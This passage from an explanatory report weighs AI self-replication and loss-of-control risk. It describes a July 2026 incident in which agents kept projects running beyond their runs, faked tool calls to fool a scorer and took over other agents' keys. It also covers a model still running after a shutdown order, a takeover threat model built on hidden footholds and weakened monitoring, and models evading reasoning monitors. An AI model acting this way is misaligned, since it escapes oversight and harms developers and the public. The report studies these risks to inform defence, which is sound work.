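AISI built RepliBench to test parts of this process separately. Its tasks cover obtaining money and computing power, copying a model's weights, starting the model on another machine and keeping it running. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that success rates on tasks of this kind rose from under 5% in 2023 to over 60% in 2025. AISI adds that the tests were simplified and that the models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions.

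The 60% doesn't mean that an agent could copy itself six times out of ten. If the process had four necessary stages and an agent succeeded at each one 60% of the time, it would complete the whole process in about 13% of attempts. Real cloud companies also investigate unpaid bills and strange traffic. But these results predate Mythos Preview and Astra, so they probably understate what the best models can now do.

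Whether copies of an AI agent would spread depends on how many new copies each one starts, on average, before somebody removes it. If the average is 0.9, 100 copies start 90 more, those start 81, and the process dies out after a total of about 1,000 copies. If it is 1.1, 100 copies grow to about 670 after 20 rounds of copying. A modest change in how fast defenders find copies could therefore determine whether the copies die out. Defenders would presumably speed up once they noticed the spread, while a capable agent might learn to hide better.

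There is much less evidence that agents would resist a shutdown. Activity in the Hugging Face attack fell considerably after many agents stopped at once, as one would expect if they had no copies elsewhere. But turning off an AI model can be hard even when it doesn't resist. Four days after ordering a complete stop, OpenAI found another version of the model running.

In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that current AI systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control but were improving in relevant areas. It also found that experts disagreed widely about how likely loss of control was. The report predates Mythos Preview, Astra and the July attack, so its assessment of current abilities is out of date.

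### Whether the July attack was a warning

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, describes how agents could cause a catastrophe without leaving the AI company. In August 2026 she wrote, in a personal capacity, that agents would probably be able to establish a hidden, lasting presence inside such a company within six months. They could then weaken its monitoring and bring newer, more capable models into the group. As the company handed more of its work to these models, the group could come to control how it developed AI. If governments and armed forces also depended on those systems by then, the agents might be able to seize power.

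Cotra bases her concern on how quickly the behaviour changed. Six months earlier, a typical case of reward hacking involved one agent editing a test or opening an answer file. In July, over 1,000 agents worked on projects that outlasted their individual runs. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators studied contained faked tool calls, in which an agent pretended to run one command but ran another. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, but the same methods could have fooled people reading the records.

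Cotra felt that the attack, compared with the earlier cases, was more than halfway to an AI takeover. No agreed scale exists for measuring that distance, so this is best read as an expert's impression. More specifically, she claims that another jump of this size in cooperation, ambition and deception could lead agents to try to keep a hidden foothold. She worries that agents might conceal the next case well enough that nobody gets another clear warning.

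The events of 19 July give her argument some support, because newer agents based on a different model used keys that earlier agents had left behind, and so took over what those agents had built. Nobody has shown that the earlier agents planned this.

#### The case for a containable failure

Like Narayanan and Kapoor, OpenAI believes that existing controls would have prevented the attack. It tested the safeguards that were on its released models at the time against the incident and concluded that they would have stopped the agents. OpenAI has not published enough detail for outsiders to check this.

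Training may also reduce the tendency itself. OpenAI gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks in a simulated setting and tested whether they would attack the surrounding systems. Sol tried in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. But AISI found in its own simulations that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. A model can evidently behave perfectly in a test modelled on the last incident and still go beyond its task in a different test.

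Another objection is that Cotra's later steps require companies to hand over far more work to AI than they do now. In its safety report on Argon, Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of its AI research, and people were still involved in the parts that AI had begun to automate. Developers therefore have time to improve their controls, though how much depends on how fast automation advances.

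Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* presents the hacking abilities of today's models as part of a long trend rather than an unexpected jump, but accepts that they pose credible risks. Cotra could agree, because the jump that worries her is in how agents behaved. OpenAI is concerned about both abilities and behaviour. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) names the July attack and Astra's abilities together as signs of growing risk, and calls for better monitoring and alignment as well as containment.

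The claim that better security would have stopped the July agents is compatible with Cotra's fear about later ones. The two views differ on whether developers' controls will still work against agents that are trying to evade them. Monitors that read a model's reasoning are among the most important of these controls. thezvi reads Google's report as showing that Argon can often defeat such monitors when it has a motive to, but that doing so makes it worse at hard tasks. This loss of performance provides some protection for now, and developers can measure whether it shrinks with each new model.
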